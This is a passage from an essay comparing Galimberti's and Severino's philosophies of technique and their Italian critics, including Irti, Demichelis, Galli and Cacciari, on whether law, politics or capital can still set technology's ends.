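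Galimberti dates the age of technique from the Nazi extermination camps. He retells an interview in which the head of the Treblinka camp says that he was not supposed to feel anything, and that he had to kill 3,000 people by evening because another load would arrive. The example supports what Galimberti says about functionaries, but not his claim that technique has no purpose, since the Nazi leaders had one, the murder of the Jews, and built an organisation to achieve it.

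Another of Galimberti's examples is doubtful. He says that Anders wrote to the pilot who bombed Hiroshima to ask what he had felt, and that the pilot answered "Nothing". Anders's well-known correspondence was with Claude Eatherly, who flew the weather plane ahead of the bomber. Eatherly was tormented by guilt, even though he had done only a small part of the work and the disaster was so large.

Galimberti and Severino disagree completely about destruction. Galimberti fears that human beings may become nothing, but Severino holds that all things are eternal, so this fear is itself nihilism in his sense. Severino does accept that things leave the circle of appearing, so even on his view a person can still dread a war after which no human being appears there any more.

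Eternity is not obviously a comfort either, because if every passing state is eternal, so is every moment of pain. According to a Doppiozero portrait of him, Severino answered that the Glory of being already contains and resolves our sufferings, and that its basic mood is Joy. That answer depends on a larger doctrine than the claim that the log in the fireplace never becomes nothing.

Galimberti credits Severino with the reversal of means and end but adds that Severino observes it "from another perspective". In *Man in the Age of Technics* he does not discuss the eternity of beings, but he complains that philosophers add to the general resignation when they ask about the *meaning* of being without asking whether man and the world can continue to exist. He names nobody, though Severino, who thought that beings cannot fail to exist, would be an obvious target. The two stayed on good enough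 terms for Galimberti to join the scientific committee of the 2019 congress on Heidegger and Severino in Brescia, whose proceedings Testoni and Goggi edited.

### Two senses of destiny

The outcome Severino forecasts is necessary only within Folly, the smaller of his two circles. He admits that from inside that circle, his own denial of becoming looks like the real madness.

Severino, though, kept the strict sense of the word *destino* for the truth that everything is eternal. *Destino della necessità* ("The destiny of necessity", 1980) connects the word with the Latin *stare*, "to stand". Destiny is what stands firm because nobody can deny it without contradiction. The "destiny of technique" is therefore only where an error leads, and it lies wholly within a truth that the error cannot alter.

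Severino's forecast is weak here because, even if a false belief has necessary consequences, people need not act on them. Many have believed all their lives in both becoming and an eternal God without noticing the conflict Severino finds between the two. His forecast depends on some pressure that makes people consistent, and rivalry provides that pressure only as long as rivals remain.

For Galimberti, destiny has already happened. "As advanced westerners", he writes, we live in technique "irremediably and without a choice". Living in something unchosen does not in itself mean being ruled by it. People do not choose their mother tongue, and it shapes what they can easily think, but they can still use it to say no. To show that technique rules people, Galimberti also needs his claim that they now feel obliged to do whatever they can do.

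Human cloning, his own example, counts against that claim. Many countries forbid it, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Severino could answer that the prohibition will give way one day, because his argument is about the future. Galimberti can't give that answer as easily, because he says that technique already rules.

### Truth or the next step

Neither Severino nor Galimberti looks to Heidegger's saving god. In 2014 Galimberti called hope useless because science and technique had grown out of the Judeo-Christian culture of dominion. Testoni and Goggi report that Severino found Heidegger ambivalent on the question. He considered Leopardi, Nietzsche and Gentile, who ruled out anything eternal, more advanced.

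Severino gives no advice about technique. He offers the truth of the larger circle, in which, as Tomatis puts it, every being is saved forever. Believing this might make someone less afraid of death, but it would not help them decide whether to support a ban on a weapon.

Galimberti does try to say how people should act, though with little hope. At the end of *Man in the Age of Technics* he asks them to enlarge their capacity to understand and imagine what they are doing. This would at least keep technique from overtaking them unawares, though it would not give them control of it. By 2014 he was gloomier and called the situation a dead end.

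Galimberti thinks the existing kinds of ethics have failed. Christian and Kantian morality judge people by their intentions, but the atomic bomb matters for its effects, not for what Robert Oppenheimer intended. Kant's rule that we should treat human beings as ends leaves open whether air and water are ends too. Max Weber and Hans Jonas proposed an ethics of responsibility, which Weber limited to foreseeable consequences. Galimberti objects that our power to act now far exceeds our power to foresee the results.

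Galimberti's own proposal is the ethics of the wayfarer. In 2014 he was still planning to write it up, and he published it as *L'etica del viandante* in 2023. Unlike a traveller, who has a destination and ignores the places in between, a wayfarer has no map and decides what to do at each obstacle, such as whether to climb a mountain or go round it, by choosing the lesser evil. Heos.it's notice of the book, also titled *L'etica del viandante* (2023), describes the wayfarer's path as a way of taking on the absence of a goal rather than as aimless anarchy.

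Galimberti's objection to Weber also applies to his own criterion. To choose the lesser evil, people have to compare consequences, which he says they can no longer foresee. Deciding step by step would help if they could correct their mistakes, but he had argued in *Man in the Age of Technics* that the whole world has become the laboratory and that many effects are now irreversible. A society that has released a long-lived poison into its groundwater often cannot turn back as a wayfarer can. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his claim that people have no identity apart from their function, because a wayfarer would need such an identity to set out.

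Severino died on 17 January 2020 (Deutsche Welle, 2020), more than three years before *L'etica del viandante* appeared, but his premises allow a reply to it. In a passage that *La Stampa* printed, Galimberti (2023) writes that the technological universe frees the world as "absolute and continuous novelty", because no prior design determines what will happen. Severino had found the same thought in Leopardi, Nietzsche and Gentile. On Severino's view, then, the wayfarer has accepted the belief underlying technique more consistently than most people have, rather than finding a way to live with technique from outside it.

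## The Italian debate and its objections

Galimberti and the jurist Natalino Irti, who both argued with Severino about technique, sat on the scientific committee of *La Filosofia Futura*, a journal he headed until his death. Most of his critics concede that technique is not a neutral tool but argue about who sets its ends.

### Does capital set the ends?

Biuso (2025), in *Tecnica e transumanesimo nel capitalismo dello spettacolo*, calls the internet an innovation but not a revolution. He argues that it belongs to no new mode of production and is simply the form that capitalist expansion now takes. Capitalism and the network are both global and ruled by an oligarchy, and both tend to occupy all of people's time and imagination. Severino had argued that capitalism first exploits the network and then serves it, but Biuso's account allows only for the exploitation.

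Carlo Galli, a political philosopher who taught at Bologna, makes a related point in his book *Tecnica*, which Demichelis (2025) reviews in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica*. Galli calls digitalisation a revolution from above, through which economic or political power tightens its hold on individuals. Technique makes irrational ends look rational, so people mistake somebody's choice for a technical necessity. For example, a delivery company may tell its riders that the algorithm has set their pay, when somebody at the company decided what the algorithm should maximise.

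Severino answered this kind of objection in a 1989 passage that Galimberti copied into *Psiche e techne* and Lanza and Abrahão reproduce. He grants that ideologies use the apparatus for their own ends, but holds that they must put its growth before those ends because they depend on it. In the interview during the Iraq war that Fondazione Bassetti quotes, he applied this to capitalism, saying technique secures the survival that capitalism believes it has to secure itself.

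This explains why the delivery company keeps improving its software, but not why it uses the improvement to cut pay rather than shorten the working day, which depends on what the owners want. Severino could accept this, because his forecast is about what happens when profit and power conflict. Biuso and Galli mostly describe businesses in which the two grow together, so their examples fit either theory.

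Galimberti is more open to the objection that people still use technique for profit. He wrote that the age of technique begins when people use technique with no end in view, "not even profit", and he thinks that age has already begun. But shareholders who dismiss a manager over poor returns are evidently still pursuing profit.

Lelio Demichelis, a sociologist at the University of Insubria, refuses to choose between capital and technique. In *Critica della (s)ragione strumentale/calcolante-industriale*, Demichelis (2021) takes his definition of technique from Galimberti, then says that technique seeks only its own growth, tolerates no limit and demands maximum performance, adding "like capitalism" after each. A later book, *Tecno-archía*, gives the history of the alliance between capital and technique. According to the summary in *Lelio Demichelis* (Cossu, 2026), the seventeenth-century scientific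 revolution upset an old balance between technique and nature, and industrial capital then found an extraordinary ally in calculation. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" divided factory work into small pieces and reassembled them under central command. Demichelis thinks the same two steps now organise society, which isolates individuals and then integrates them.

Demichelis's best evidence that technique is more than an instrument of capital comes from communism. Lenin, he writes, was more Taylorist than Taylor, and Soviet managers idolised Henry Ford. Factory discipline survived the change of owners, much as Severino would expect. Yet Demichelis challenges Severino's forecast more seriously than this agreement suggests. If technique and capital always strengthen each other, the conflict between power and profit never arises, and there is no reason for capitalism to decline.

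### Can law and politics still choose?

On 8 February 2000, at a conference in Catania, Irti and Severino debated whether people can regulate technique or whether technique itself becomes the rule. They published their positions, with a second round of replies, in *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (Irti and Severino, 2001). Irti restated his view in a newspaper article on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which Fondazione Bassetti quotes. He rejects the position that whatever conforms to technique is lawful and whatever departs from it is unlawful, so that technique shapes the law instead of being regulated by it. Irti thinks this credits technique with the attributes of ancient gods. He sees in law, and in the political conflict behind it, a different power, just as secular and earthly, that can resist technique.

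From 2002 Irti wrote about legal nihilism, roughly the view that laws rest only on the will of those who make them. He therefore shares Severino's belief that the eternal limits have gone, and he sets one will against another rather than appealing to natural law or God.

Severino's general argument suggests the reply that if law is only will, it counts only as far as lawmakers can enforce it, and today they get that power from technique. Nicoletta Cusano, who directs *La Filosofia Futura*, presents the difficulty as a paradox in an essay that Ferro and Taddio introduce in *Etica e tecnica nell'era digitale* (2022). Ethics consists in the need to limit technique and care for human beings, but human beings also need the technique they want to limit.

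The paradox is less damaging than it sounds. A coastguard needs boats and radar, but it still stops trawlers from emptying a fishing ground. And within one country, a law binds all competitors at once, so a company that obeys it does not fall behind.

Italy's rejection of nuclear power tests the idea that technique is destiny. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power, and governments then closed the country's reactors. In 2011 voters rejected an attempt to bring it back. Severino could point out that Italy went on importing electricity, some of it from French reactors, and depended on its neighbours as a result. Even so, Italians made a choice, and it held for decades. But it limited only one technique, not technique in general, since Italians burned gas instead.

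Lawmakers also face a timing problem. Colaiori (2022), in *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell’informazione*, returns to the exchange between Irti and Severino and treats lawmaking as out of step with technique. This is a difficulty for Irti whether or not one accepts Severino's philosophy, because a parliament may have the power to forbid something and still act only after millions of people depend on it.

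Galli wants politicians to free themselves from technique and think about ends again. He regards technique as useful production, not as a disease that needs a cure. He argues that people can understand and manage it because technical rationality "is not the whole of reason" and they can think critically about it. Galimberti would answer that politicians decide only where technique has left gaps. The nuclear votes are hard to reconcile with that answer, since electricity supply is hardly a gap in the apparatus.

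In a 2021 essay, Demichelis wanted citizens and workers to decide on an innovation before companies introduce it. He also quotes Claudio Napoleoni, an economist who had moved away from Marxism, against this kind of hope. Napoleoni said that every attempt to impose a non-technical condition on technique had failed, and called such attempts "absolutely pathetic". The 1987 vote shows that "every" is too strong. But Demichelis later moved closer to Napoleoni's view. According to Cossu, he now holds that nobody can reform the union of technique and capital from within and that only a revolutionary negation could end it, though he admits he doesn't know who would carry it out.

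Massimo Cacciari, a philosopher and former mayor of Venice, leaves more room for choice. In *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Cacciari (2025) finds the idea of an almost unlimited technique already in Sophocles, whose chorus in *Antigone* sings that man has a remedy for everything except death. He considers it new that people can alter their own biological line, which makes them objects of technique as well as its subjects. He thinks artificial intelligence has brought them to a crossroads. Machines could free them from all work that does not express who they are, and "nothing logically forbids" this. But companies are instead building an intelligence designed to obey, and workers who cannot match its efficiency become superfluous. Cacciari thinks there may still be time to react.

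Cacciari therefore rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed, but he explains why people are heading the wrong way much as Severino does, by pointing to competition. A worker who refuses to imitate the machine loses the job to one who imitates it. Cacciari does not say who could suspend that competition.

He also argues that an artificial intelligence can never be free, because it would know itself as the product of definite makers, whereas the causes behind a human being are too complex for anyone to determine. He adds that nobody would spend billions on a machine that could refuse. If he is right, artificial intelligence remains a means controlled by its makers, which contradicts Galimberti's claim that no group can master the apparatus. But the argument assumes that the makers will succeed in building an obedient machine.

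### Is technique an abstraction?

Galli warns that technique is hard to isolate and "too easy" to exaggerate and to "ontologise", that is, to treat as a being with an essence. Many philosophers outside Italy had come to a similar view by the 1980s. Lanza and Abrahão recount that these philosophers turned from the essence of technique to particular artefacts and systems, and thought that Heidegger and Hans Jonas had little to say about how engineers design things. Galimberti has remained almost unknown among them. Lanza and Abrahão did not find his name in the sixteen chapters of *Italian Philosophy of Technology*, a 2021 collection meant to present Italian work to an international public.

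The details of engineering matter because Severino and Galimberti both make claims about the aims of technical thinking. If Severino is right to separate technique in its authentic sense from the sciences' idea of it, however, no such detail can count against him.

Efficiency compares results with means, so somebody has to decide which results to count. For example, an engineer might have to choose between two water pumps for a village. One lifts 100 litres per unit of fuel, but only a specialist can repair it. The other lifts 80 litres, and the villagers can mend it themselves in an hour. The first is more efficient if the engineer counts fuel, and the second may be if she counts days with running water. She therefore cannot use the rationality that Galimberti calls technique to choose a pump until someone has supplied a purpose.

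He could reply that the available pumps have already shaped what the villagers want. This is plausible for some wants, such as a garden with a sprinkler, but people wanted drinking water before anyone invented a pump.

Severino's version, in which technique aims at the capacity to achieve ends of *any* kind, has a similar problem. If one country has better hospitals and another has better missiles, neither simply has more capacity than the other. A war between them would produce a ranking, but only for the purposes of war. "The growth of power" gets a definite meaning mainly from rivalry, which determines what each side has to be better at. Severino can appeal to rivalry because it is already part of his argument. Galimberti mostly leaves it out, so he has more trouble saying what the apparatus is getting better at.

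### What stands without the eternity of beings

Catholic critics have mostly disputed Severino's metaphysics, not his forecast. One was Cornelio Fabro, a priest and scholar of Thomas Aquinas. Severino's *Essenza del nichilismo* cites Fabro's text on Severino's philosophical position, according to a footnote in Cabella (2020). Fabro was known for his work on participation, the doctrine that creatures receive their being from God rather than having it of themselves. On this doctrine, there is no contradiction in saying that a log once did not exist, because the log never had being by necessity.

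The doctrine bears on technique only through Severino's claim that God and modern technique express the same nihilism. A Thomist can reply that creation differs in kind from manufacture, because a carpenter rearranges wood that already exists, whereas God gives the wood its existence and its nature. If things have natures, people have a reason to respect certain limits even if everything passes away.

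Severino answered that an eternal lawgiver would fix the future in advance, so nothing really new could happen. Christian philosophers have denied this at least since Boethius, who argued in the sixth century that God sees all of time at once without making events necessary. Whether or not Boethius was right, belief in becoming does not lead to the end of all eternal limits as directly as Severino thought.

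In the volume that Toniolo and Testoni edited, Ines Testoni supports her argument against a first cause with the example of a quantum particle that comes out of nothing and returns to it. The example does not work because the vacuum in which physicists describe particles appearing is a state of a quantum field, which has properties and obeys laws, while Severino's argument depends on absolute nothingness.

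In the preface to the same volume, Toniolo recalls a more practical objection from Cardinal Angelo Scola, who debated with Severino in Padua in 2009. Scola said that technoscience prolongs life while hiding death, but cannot rid people of the "background noise" that death makes throughout their lives. If Scola is right, religion keeps a task that technique cannot take over. This is compatible with Severino's forecast, since he predicted only that Christianity would lose its place as the supreme end, and people could still need the comfort it gives.

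Severino's forecast requires only that people believe in becoming, so one can accept it without accepting his thesis that beings are eternal. His arguments about the pressure of rivalry and the change of ends hold even if the log really does become nothing. *Emanuele Severino and the lógos of téchne* (2024) likewise presents his philosophy as an account of what follows from our belief that we can transform the world.

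If beings are not eternal, however, Severino cannot call the age of technique Folly or promise a truth beyond it in which nothing is ever lost. His readers would then have more reason than he did to fear technique, because its weapons could really annihilate what they strike.

### Does Galimberti overstate his case?

Two Brazilian studies examine *Psiche e techne* closely. Castro (2024), in *A idade da técnica*, objects to its starting point. Heidegger said that the essence of man is existence, meaning roughly that human beings are open to the world and to their own possibilities. Galimberti moves this idea into biology and explains it by humans' lack of instincts. For Castro, this abandons the refusal of naturalism that made Heidegger's approach valuable, an objection that matters only to readers who share that refusal.

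Galimberti treats language as a substitute for action that relieves people of having to act physically. Castro replies that language also creates actions that could not exist without it. Because of language, moving a piece of wood can be a move in chess, and signing a sheet of paper can be a promise. This matters for the argument about technique because people use promises and laws, among other means, to bind themselves not to do what they can do. Someone who thinks of language mainly as a way of saving effort is likely to underrate these restraints.

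Castro also finds Galimberti's conclusion self-defeating. Galimberti claims that "individual", "identity" and "freedom" belong to a pre-technological age and no longer describe human beings. Castro argues that if these categories had failed completely, nobody could have written *Psiche e techne*, since interpreting an age requires someone who still understands it in human terms. Galimberti has a partial defence, because a person can use old words to report that they are ceasing to apply, as a scholar can write in Latin about the decline of Latin. But just as that scholar must still know Latin, Galimberti must still understand the categories he says have failed. The objection therefore refutes the claim that technique has become absolute, but leaves open whether it is becoming so.

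Galimberti partly admits this himself. On the last two pages, under the heading "It is not yet night", he writes that technique is not yet totalitarian, because four fifths of humanity live on technical products without having a technical mentality. He seems not to notice how much this weakens his thesis that technique is an environment which forms the people who live in it. If most people can use its products and still think differently, living with technique does not by itself produce a technical mentality. He could reply that they only need more time, but he would then be making a forecast, like Severino, rather than describing the present.

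Lanza and Abrahão go further and deny that Galimberti is a techno-pessimist. They find in his book three human capacities that could counter the rule of technique: adaptation, anticipation and imagination. They are right that he does not condemn technique as such, since he thinks the species would not have survived without it. He is also not a complete fatalist, since he says on the last page, in a passage they quote, that we must *prevent* the age of technique from becoming the point at which people ask only what technique can do with them.

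Their evidence for the three capacities is weaker. In one passage they cite on adaptation, the apparatus no longer needs open coercion because individuals can fit into it without explicit effort. This describes how people submit rather than how they resist. In the passage on anticipation, a glass is a container for someone about to drink and a blunt weapon for someone about to attack. The example is part of a general theory of how things acquire meaning, not a plan for regaining control. On imagination, Galimberti complains that people can now produce far more than they can imagine.

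Lanza and Abrahão conclude that human beings could become subjects again. Galimberti is much less hopeful. In a sentence they quote, he says that a wider awareness would be "far from being sufficient to dominate technique".
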